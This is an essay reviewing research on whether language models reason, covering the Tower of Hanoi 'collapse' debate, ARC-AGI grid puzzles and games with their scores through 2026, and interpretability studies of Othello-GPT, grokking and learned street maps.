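Most of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, then moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1.

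On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain point, both kinds solved almost nothing, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs. Near the collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference. The paper concludes that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity and may face "fundamental barriers".

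### Applying the formula to the discs

The next table shows what to expect from a model that makes independent mistakes at a constant rate and never corrects them. It also gives the length of the answer, at about ten tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
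| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% | 4% |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right follows rules extremely well by most standards, but it would still almost never solve the puzzle with 15 discs. So a collapse in the total score is not, on its own, evidence that anything inside the model collapsed.

DeepSeek-R1's results fit this account well. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it should solve about 3% of the puzzles with nine discs, or fewer than one in 25 attempts. Its actual success rate was close to zero, so the same accuracy per move is enough to explain the drop.

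Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit a constant error rate less well. With eight discs, its first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2% per move. A model with that error rate would solve only about half of the puzzles with five discs, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. It sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. So the collapse is due partly to the length of the task and partly to something about larger stacks, perhaps the difficulty of keeping track of them.

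The paper's own test of this explanation is weaker than it looks. Shojaee and colleagues found that R1 still collapsed at temperature 0, and concluded that the sampling of long answers was not to blame. But temperature 0 only removes mistakes from random choice. A model whose most probable next move is wrong once in every hundred moves will still fail a long puzzle.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

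The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had reached their token limit. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for twelve discs but not for thirteen. Apple's researchers had tested larger stacks than that, and their revised paper drops them.

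This cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models stop early by choice, and cites an output stating that the list would be cut short to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the typical failure was a wrong move early in the list, about 15–20% of the way through for eight discs, which a decision to stop would not produce. *BeyondBench* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that listed 22 correct moves for seven discs and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves and reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves, although the shortest solution takes 127.

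Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of the list of moves itself. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable percentages. The models evidently had the procedure, which suggests that their trouble lay in carrying it out over many moves. The result is weaker evidence of how they acquired the procedure, because the program is a standard exercise for students and a model could have memorised it.

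For that reason, Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a teacher would not set an integral with 1,023 steps and give no marks to a student who got 1,022 of them right. The researchers also did not give the puzzles to people. Firestone's approach would be to ask people to write out 255 moves with no discs in front of them and no chance to revise the finished list. Many would probably fail, and few psychologists would conclude that those people could not reason.

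The revised paper puts more weight on the experiment in which the models received the solution procedure and did no better. That result would be troubling if the procedure were easy to follow, but the one for the Tower of Hanoi repeatedly calls itself, so anyone following it on paper has to remember a series of unfinished tasks. A simpler rule gives the same moves: on every odd-numbered move, shift the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and on every even-numbered move, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. For Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of counters, the procedure was to try possible moves and back up after dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so this experiment hardly tested whether models can carry out prescribed steps.

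The clearest fault in the original paper was in a river-crossing puzzle. Several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that Apple's researchers had tested such cases and scored every answer as a failure. This is a clear benchmark artefact, because a model that correctly saw that the task was impossible got the same zero as one that understood nothing.

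The revised paper leaves those cases out. It notes that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and that Claude typically went wrong by the fourth. Neither output limits nor accumulated slips can explain a failure on the fourth move. The paper suggests that the models may have seen few river-crossing puzzles in training and many Towers of Hanoi. This would resemble GPT-4's success with popular ciphers and failure with rare ones. However, the puzzle of three pairs and a boat for two is very old and better known as the jealous husbands problem, so it may not have been rare in training.

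### Later replications

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river crossing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, where puzzles are solvable only with up to three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

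The solution for 100 pairs is a simple loop. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back and fetches the next, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their agent. Five pairs with a three-person boat need far fewer crossings, but hardly any sequence works. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and accuracy per step in one puzzle can't be assumed to hold in another. Gemini's success also shows that the failure with three pairs was a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general.

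The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. This is strong evidence against output limits as the cause, but it does not rule out accumulated slips, because Gemini still had to get all 255 moves right across the requests. When two copies of Gemini took turns and discussed the moves, they did worse, struggling from four discs onwards. In most of those attempts, they made no illegal moves but moved discs back and forth endlessly.

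Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle that showed the current position after each move and blocked illegal ones, so the models had much less to keep track of. They failed with fewer discs than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, which suggests that losing track of the discs was not the only cause of their earlier failures. In the simulated puzzle, they often returned to earlier positions and repeated the moves they had made there before, although they could see the full history.

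Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely the execution of fixed patterns. However, their evidence is a single run at each size, on models without the extended reasoning that had helped in Apple's tests. The harness also made the task harder by asking for each move separately. A model that writes the whole solution at once can continue a familiar pattern, but here it had to work out its place in the plan before every move. Still, a player with a firm grasp of the recursive method could find the right move from any position, and these models could not do so reliably beyond a handful of discs. In 2025 they could write the procedure as a program but could not reliably follow it for a few hundred moves.

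## ARC-AGI puzzles and games built to demand new skills

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzles that François Chollet has been designing since 2019 are meant to be unfamiliar to the solver. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published that year, he argues that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough human knowledge or supplying enough training data. The score then reflects what the developer put in, and may not show how well the system would learn anything else.

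Suppose two programs play a board game equally well, but one practised on ten million games and the other on fifty. Most people would expect the second program to learn the next game faster, but a match between the two wouldn't reveal this difference. Chollet therefore proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his formula, a system scores higher when its skills extend further beyond the situations it met in training, and lower when it needed more built-in knowledge and experience to acquire them.

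Nobody can measure a real system's knowledge and experience in the units this formula needs, so Chollet built a test that is supposed to require very little of either.

### One grid puzzle

A puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every puzzle has its own rule and requires only knowledge that children acquire by about the age of four, such as what counts as an object and how to count a few of them.

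People see colours, but language models usually receive the grids as digits, with 0 for an empty cell. Here is a small puzzle modelled on a real one:

```
First example              Second example             Test
0 1 1 0      0 0 0 0       3 3 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 6 6 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
4 4 4 0  →   4 4 4 0       0 7 7 0  →   0 7 7 0       2 2 0 0  →  ?
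0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
0 0 2 2      0 0 0 0       0 5 5 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 8 8
```

In both examples, the top and bottom shapes disappear and the middle one stays, so the answer to the test is a grid that contains only the two 2s in the third row. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. According to Chollet's December 2024 announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The announcement also reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing.

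Whether o3 had overtaken people depends on which group it is compared with. Two testers had scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, while a larger group averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

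| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 85.0% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The competition winners and the commercial models worked under very different conditions. Competition entries run offline, with a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition and took the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams also passed the 85% threshold.

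*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model separately write and test programs meant to turn the example inputs into the example outputs. Another step inspects the programs and revises the answers. Because the system can automatically check programs against the examples, it can discard many wrong rules before it answers.

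Some puzzles can be solved without any earlier training. CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle in front of it, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the grids. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Because it had no other puzzles to remember, this is a very clear case of learning a new rule from a few examples. It also shows that a system can score 20% on that test without anything like general intelligence.

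### Practice puzzles by the million

The foundation keeps the scoring puzzles secret, so a model can't recite the answers. But a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the range of possible rules densely enough, every secret puzzle will closely resemble one of them. This is soft contamination on a very large scale, and it means Chollet's argument applies to his own test, since enough training data can produce skill at ARC puzzles too.

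Chollet and colleagues believe that this has happened, "accidentally or intentionally". Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. ARC assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A model that knew the ten colour names but guessed which digit each belonged to would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

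That is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that practice explains the score, because the colour key appears wherever people discuss or display these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped. The 2025 competition winner relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles and still reached only 24%, so practice was not sufficient for a small model at that time. (That o3 had trained on the public ARC puzzles is a lesser concern, since the foundation publishes those puzzles partly for training.)

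### The rules that models state

A correct grid can also come from a rule the puzzle's designer never intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked three models to state the rule along with the answer, and compared the models' rules with rules people had written.

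The small puzzle above is based on one of theirs. A person gave the intended rule, which is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits both examples above but fails on the test grid, where all three shapes have two cells, because it would remove the 2s and the 6s and leave the 8s. OpenAI's o3 proposed deleting every shape of the smallest size, which works in the first example but would leave the second grid empty.

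Gemini's rule depends on the order of the digits, which were only meant as labels for colours. People looking at coloured squares have no such cue. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour could test how much models rely on that order, since the intended rule would still work.

On grids given as digits, o3 got 77.1% right at medium effort, Gemini 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People got 73.0% right when shown the grids as pictures. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so the accuracy scores overstated how well the models grasped the concepts.

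When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy instead understated what the models had worked out. It fell to between 4% and 6%, although o3 reached 29.2% when it could run Python. Many of the rules the models stated were still the intended ones, but the models often could not produce the correct grid, partly because they misjudged its size.

A model may not have used the rule it states, but Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. The comparison with people is less secure because the original study collected people's rules only for the puzzles they had solved, which leaves out what they were thinking when they failed.

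A shortcut that works on one test grid may fail on another, so using more test grids per puzzle should expose it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model had either the right rule or none for each puzzle, a 63.5% average would mean that it completely solved about 63.5% of puzzles. If its errors were spread at random, it would completely solve about 1%. The actual results fall in between, which suggests that the models had a reliable rule for some puzzles and one that worked only sometimes for many others. Mistakes in writing out a grid would also lower the share of complete solutions. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, so the result may not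 hold for the strongest closed ones.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded to the overfitting by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The model's instructions are essentially that it is playing a game and should win.

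The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its designers tried to keep the games new. They avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing games. They also checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one 400-line program could replace two 400-line solutions, the games were probably too alike.

Twenty-five games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are used only for the competition. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the others, so scores on the different sets are not comparable.

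The foundation let ten people try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

Scores depend on the number of moves as well as on winning. For each level, the scoring divides a human move count by the player's and squares the result, with a limit on the credit for beating the human count. The human count is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a model finishes three of a game's five levels:

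| Level | Human moves | Model's moves | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 |

Its score for the game is (0.25 + 2 + 0.75) / 15, or 20%. A player who finishes everything in twice the human number of moves gets 25%. The harness stops a model at five times the human number, so a model that always finished just before the cutoff would get 4%.

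### What the early models did wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models must have left most levels unfinished, because completing every level, even at the slowest possible pace, would have scored about ten times as much.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recorded attempts at the public games. The most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did but did not work out what it was for. In one game, Opus found by its fourth move that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern.

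The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played a key-matching game as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and so wasted its moves. This kind of failure is unusual because knowledge from training made the model play worse.

Models sometimes completed a level while misunderstanding the game, so a count of completed levels can overstate how well they understood it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake. The next one required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

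### Memory between moves

In July, OpenAI argued that the official harness had caused much of this confusion, because it discarded the models' private reasoning after every move. A model could still see its earlier moves and any short notes it had written in its replies. The harness also dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record holds only about 42 grids, while one level of a public game takes about 50 moves.

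OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. One setting kept the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it.

Some coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. The official figures come from the semi-private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the standard harness. If the settings had tripled that score too, it would have reached roughly 22%, still below Opus 5. That is only a rough guess, but it shows why scores from the two sets of games should not be compared directly.

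In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning and used compaction, which the foundation calls a provider adapter. These are the official scores for several models, including later ones that Faisal reports:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
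| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the number of moves Astra and people needed. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI system to need many more moves than a person.

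Counting moves somewhat favours a machine, because the measure ignores thinking between moves. The foundation paid its human testers for completing games rather than for using few moves, and a person with 20 minutes and no notepad may find it quicker to press a key than to work out what it would do. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers were paid about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

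### Did the harness supply the ability?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. The fair comparison, on the same games under the same conditions, is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, so the title overstates the harness's role. Better memory did not close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol either. It reached only 38.3% with both settings on the easier public games.

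The main argument that the low scores understated the models' ability is that the memory settings include no information about the games and that OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but that would not show that the person could not learn games. Chollet himself accepts general settings that were not developed for the benchmark and that any customer can use, as long as the foundation reports them clearly.

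Other harnesses do include help with the games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A harness that encodes a strategy for certain games helps where that strategy applies. Astra's adapter raised the score to nearly 100% across 55 unseen games, so it must have been doing something more general.

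But under the standard harness, a model could have recorded its theories and plans in its replies, which stayed available for the next move. Deciding what to record is arguably part of learning an unfamiliar game. The foundation agrees, and thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. If that is right, the adapter does some of the work that the test was meant to measure.

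However, Astra's score rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was turned off. There should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the long record. Losing the record of earlier events may have lowered the models' scores more than losing their earlier reasoning did.

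I think the adapter score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games, because the standard score also measures how well it keeps notes. It is still unclear whether GPT-5.5 can learn them. Its score of 0.43% shows that it could not do so under the original conditions, but some of its failures came within the first few moves and others may have come from lost memory. Running it with the adapter on the semi-private games would separate these two kinds of failure.

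### What a high score on new games establishes

Astra could have recited solutions to the semi-private games only if they had leaked. Luck is also an implausible explanation, because the designers rejected any level after the first that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. A single misleading cue would be unlikely to work across dozens of games with different mechanics and several levels each.

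Further evidence comes from the working models of the games that Astra built during play. In its notes on a game that involves extending and retracting coloured arms, it recorded the length of each arm, the position of each control and a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When the foundation separately let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving guards. It checked the program's predictions against what happened next.

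The results do not show how much practice Astra had already had on similar games. The foundation's paper defines domain-specific overfitting as preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many artificial look-alikes. The official leaderboard is supposed to discount such preparation "to the extent possible", but the foundation can't inspect a closed model's training data. The preview games had been public since July 2025, more than a year before Astra's release, so there was time to build imitations. I have no evidence that OpenAI did so.

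A purpose-built system can score highly on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, using a system that ran offline. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. The entry did not train on the test games, but one of its selected versions used reinforcement learning on earlier attempts to improve the underlying model. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether a system had been prepared for games of this kind.

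Heavy practice matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, because a skill earns less credit the more practice it took. It matters less if ability is judged by transfer. A system that learns the rules of almost any small, closed game in fewer moves than most people has a genuine ability to do that, even if it took millions of practice games to develop. It is not yet known how far the ability extends beyond such games.

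The change from grid puzzles to games in 2026 tested whether skill at one would transfer to the other. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 0.43% on the games, although neither requires prior knowledge beyond the same basic understanding of objects and space. Its skill at finding rules in finished examples evidently did not carry over to finding them by experiment. The games also require exploration, memory and working out unknown goals, so practice on grid puzzles alone cannot explain the gap. Still, anyone who took the 85.0% as a measure of general fluid intelligence would have expected a much higher score on the games.

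The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, calls Astra an apparent advance but says the key unknown is how robust its symbolic models are. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the games with an adapter, still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on the work tasks that Hong set. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as discovering hidden rules.

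## Board games, maps and arithmetic inside the network

GPT-6 Astra wrote notes describing the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played them. But notes are output, and several kinds of process can produce good output. Researchers who have a network's weights can examine the process directly.

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from these activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. They usually train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input.

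A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. Similarly, a network could identify the hospital from a chest X-ray, but this alone did not show that the pneumonia classifiers relied on the hospital. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change its activations partway through the computation so that a probe would read a different fact, then let the network finish. If the output changes to match, the network must have been using that information.

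### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on all the moves before it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with each playable square as a separate word, and no information about the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of whole games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without the games that start with one of the opening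 moves (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. For the intervention, they took 1,000 positions and edited the activations so that the probe's output changed for one square. If the network used this internal board, its top choices should now be the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against those moves, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been recalling those positions from training.

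Those probes were fairly complex, so they might have computed part of the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They found that the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black and white. A linear probe, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations, was right 99.6% of the time with these labels, but never much more than 75% of the time with black and white.

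The internal board explains only part of the network's play. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the internal board and a simpler rule.

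The training data made a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this version usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves, it failed immediately, while the version trained on random games continued almost perfectly. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules. The championship set also had fewer than 1% as many games as the random set, so the comparison cannot show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

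Larger language models can also learn the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Addition on a circle

Othello-GPT shows that a network can keep track of a hidden situation, and a much smaller network shows how one can learn an exact procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 is 17 past a full turn. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

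The network soon got every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had stored the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then the network was working with angles. It places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and going all the way round has no effect on the result. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

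cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then scores every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113), added up over *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For 70 + 60 and the answer 17, the bracket is 113. The angle in each cosine is then a whole number of turns, so each cosine equals 1 and the score is 5 if all five terms have equal weight. The answer 18 scores about −2. Several values of *k* are necessary because one alone barely separates some answers. With *k* = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but with all five values it scores only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

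The researchers checked this account by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five terms made its predictions considerably worse. Removing everything except the parts that belong to these terms made the predictions better.

Because they knew the procedure, Nanda and colleagues could also track how it developed during training. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure, but its score on new sums stayed poor. It then discarded the memorised answers, and the score jumped. At pass 9,000, a test on new sums would have suggested that the network had only memorised, when it had already built most of a general solution.

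The networks dropped the stored answers because of weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the weights unless they are useful. Weight decay penalises large weights, which ordinary training error does not, and this favoured the trigonometric procedure because it needed smaller weights than the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never switched to the procedure. With enough training sums, they learned to solve new ones without any delay.

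*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained under different settings reached the right answers on the same task through qualitatively different mechanisms.

### A taxi that loses its place

Modular addition and random Othello games are tidy problems with plentiful data. Vafa and colleagues chose a messier one, the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. They trained networks on lists of directions, each giving a starting point, a destination and then the turns, such as north or south-west. Some networks trained on shortest routes and others on random walks.

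Nearly every turn that the networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible. But legal next steps can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four on a board with 1,000 rows. Players may use any column that is not full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

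The researchers therefore tested longer stretches. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The shortest-route network treated the two routes alike only 10% of the time, and the random-walk network 50%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. Detours also made the shortest-route network fail more often. It normally completed 99% of its routes, but this fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

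The random-walk network now appears to have recovered the street map, although Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside it and found an accurate map. They also edited the network's record of the taxi's position, changing it to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It did so in 8% of cases after an edit with randomly chosen intersections, and never without an edit.

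The errors come from how the network tracks its position on the map. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over. This mostly happens when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the network's normal inputs but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

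Vafa and colleagues had tested whether random errors could explain their map by adding them to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did. But a network that has lost track of its position may make different mistakes from one that occasionally misreports a turn. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of fully legal routes rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the test with two routes to the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Much of the failure on the second test therefore remained.

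Their comparison of the networks is less kind to the ones trained on efficient routes:

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with varied traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Street connections recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Destination reached despite frequent forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

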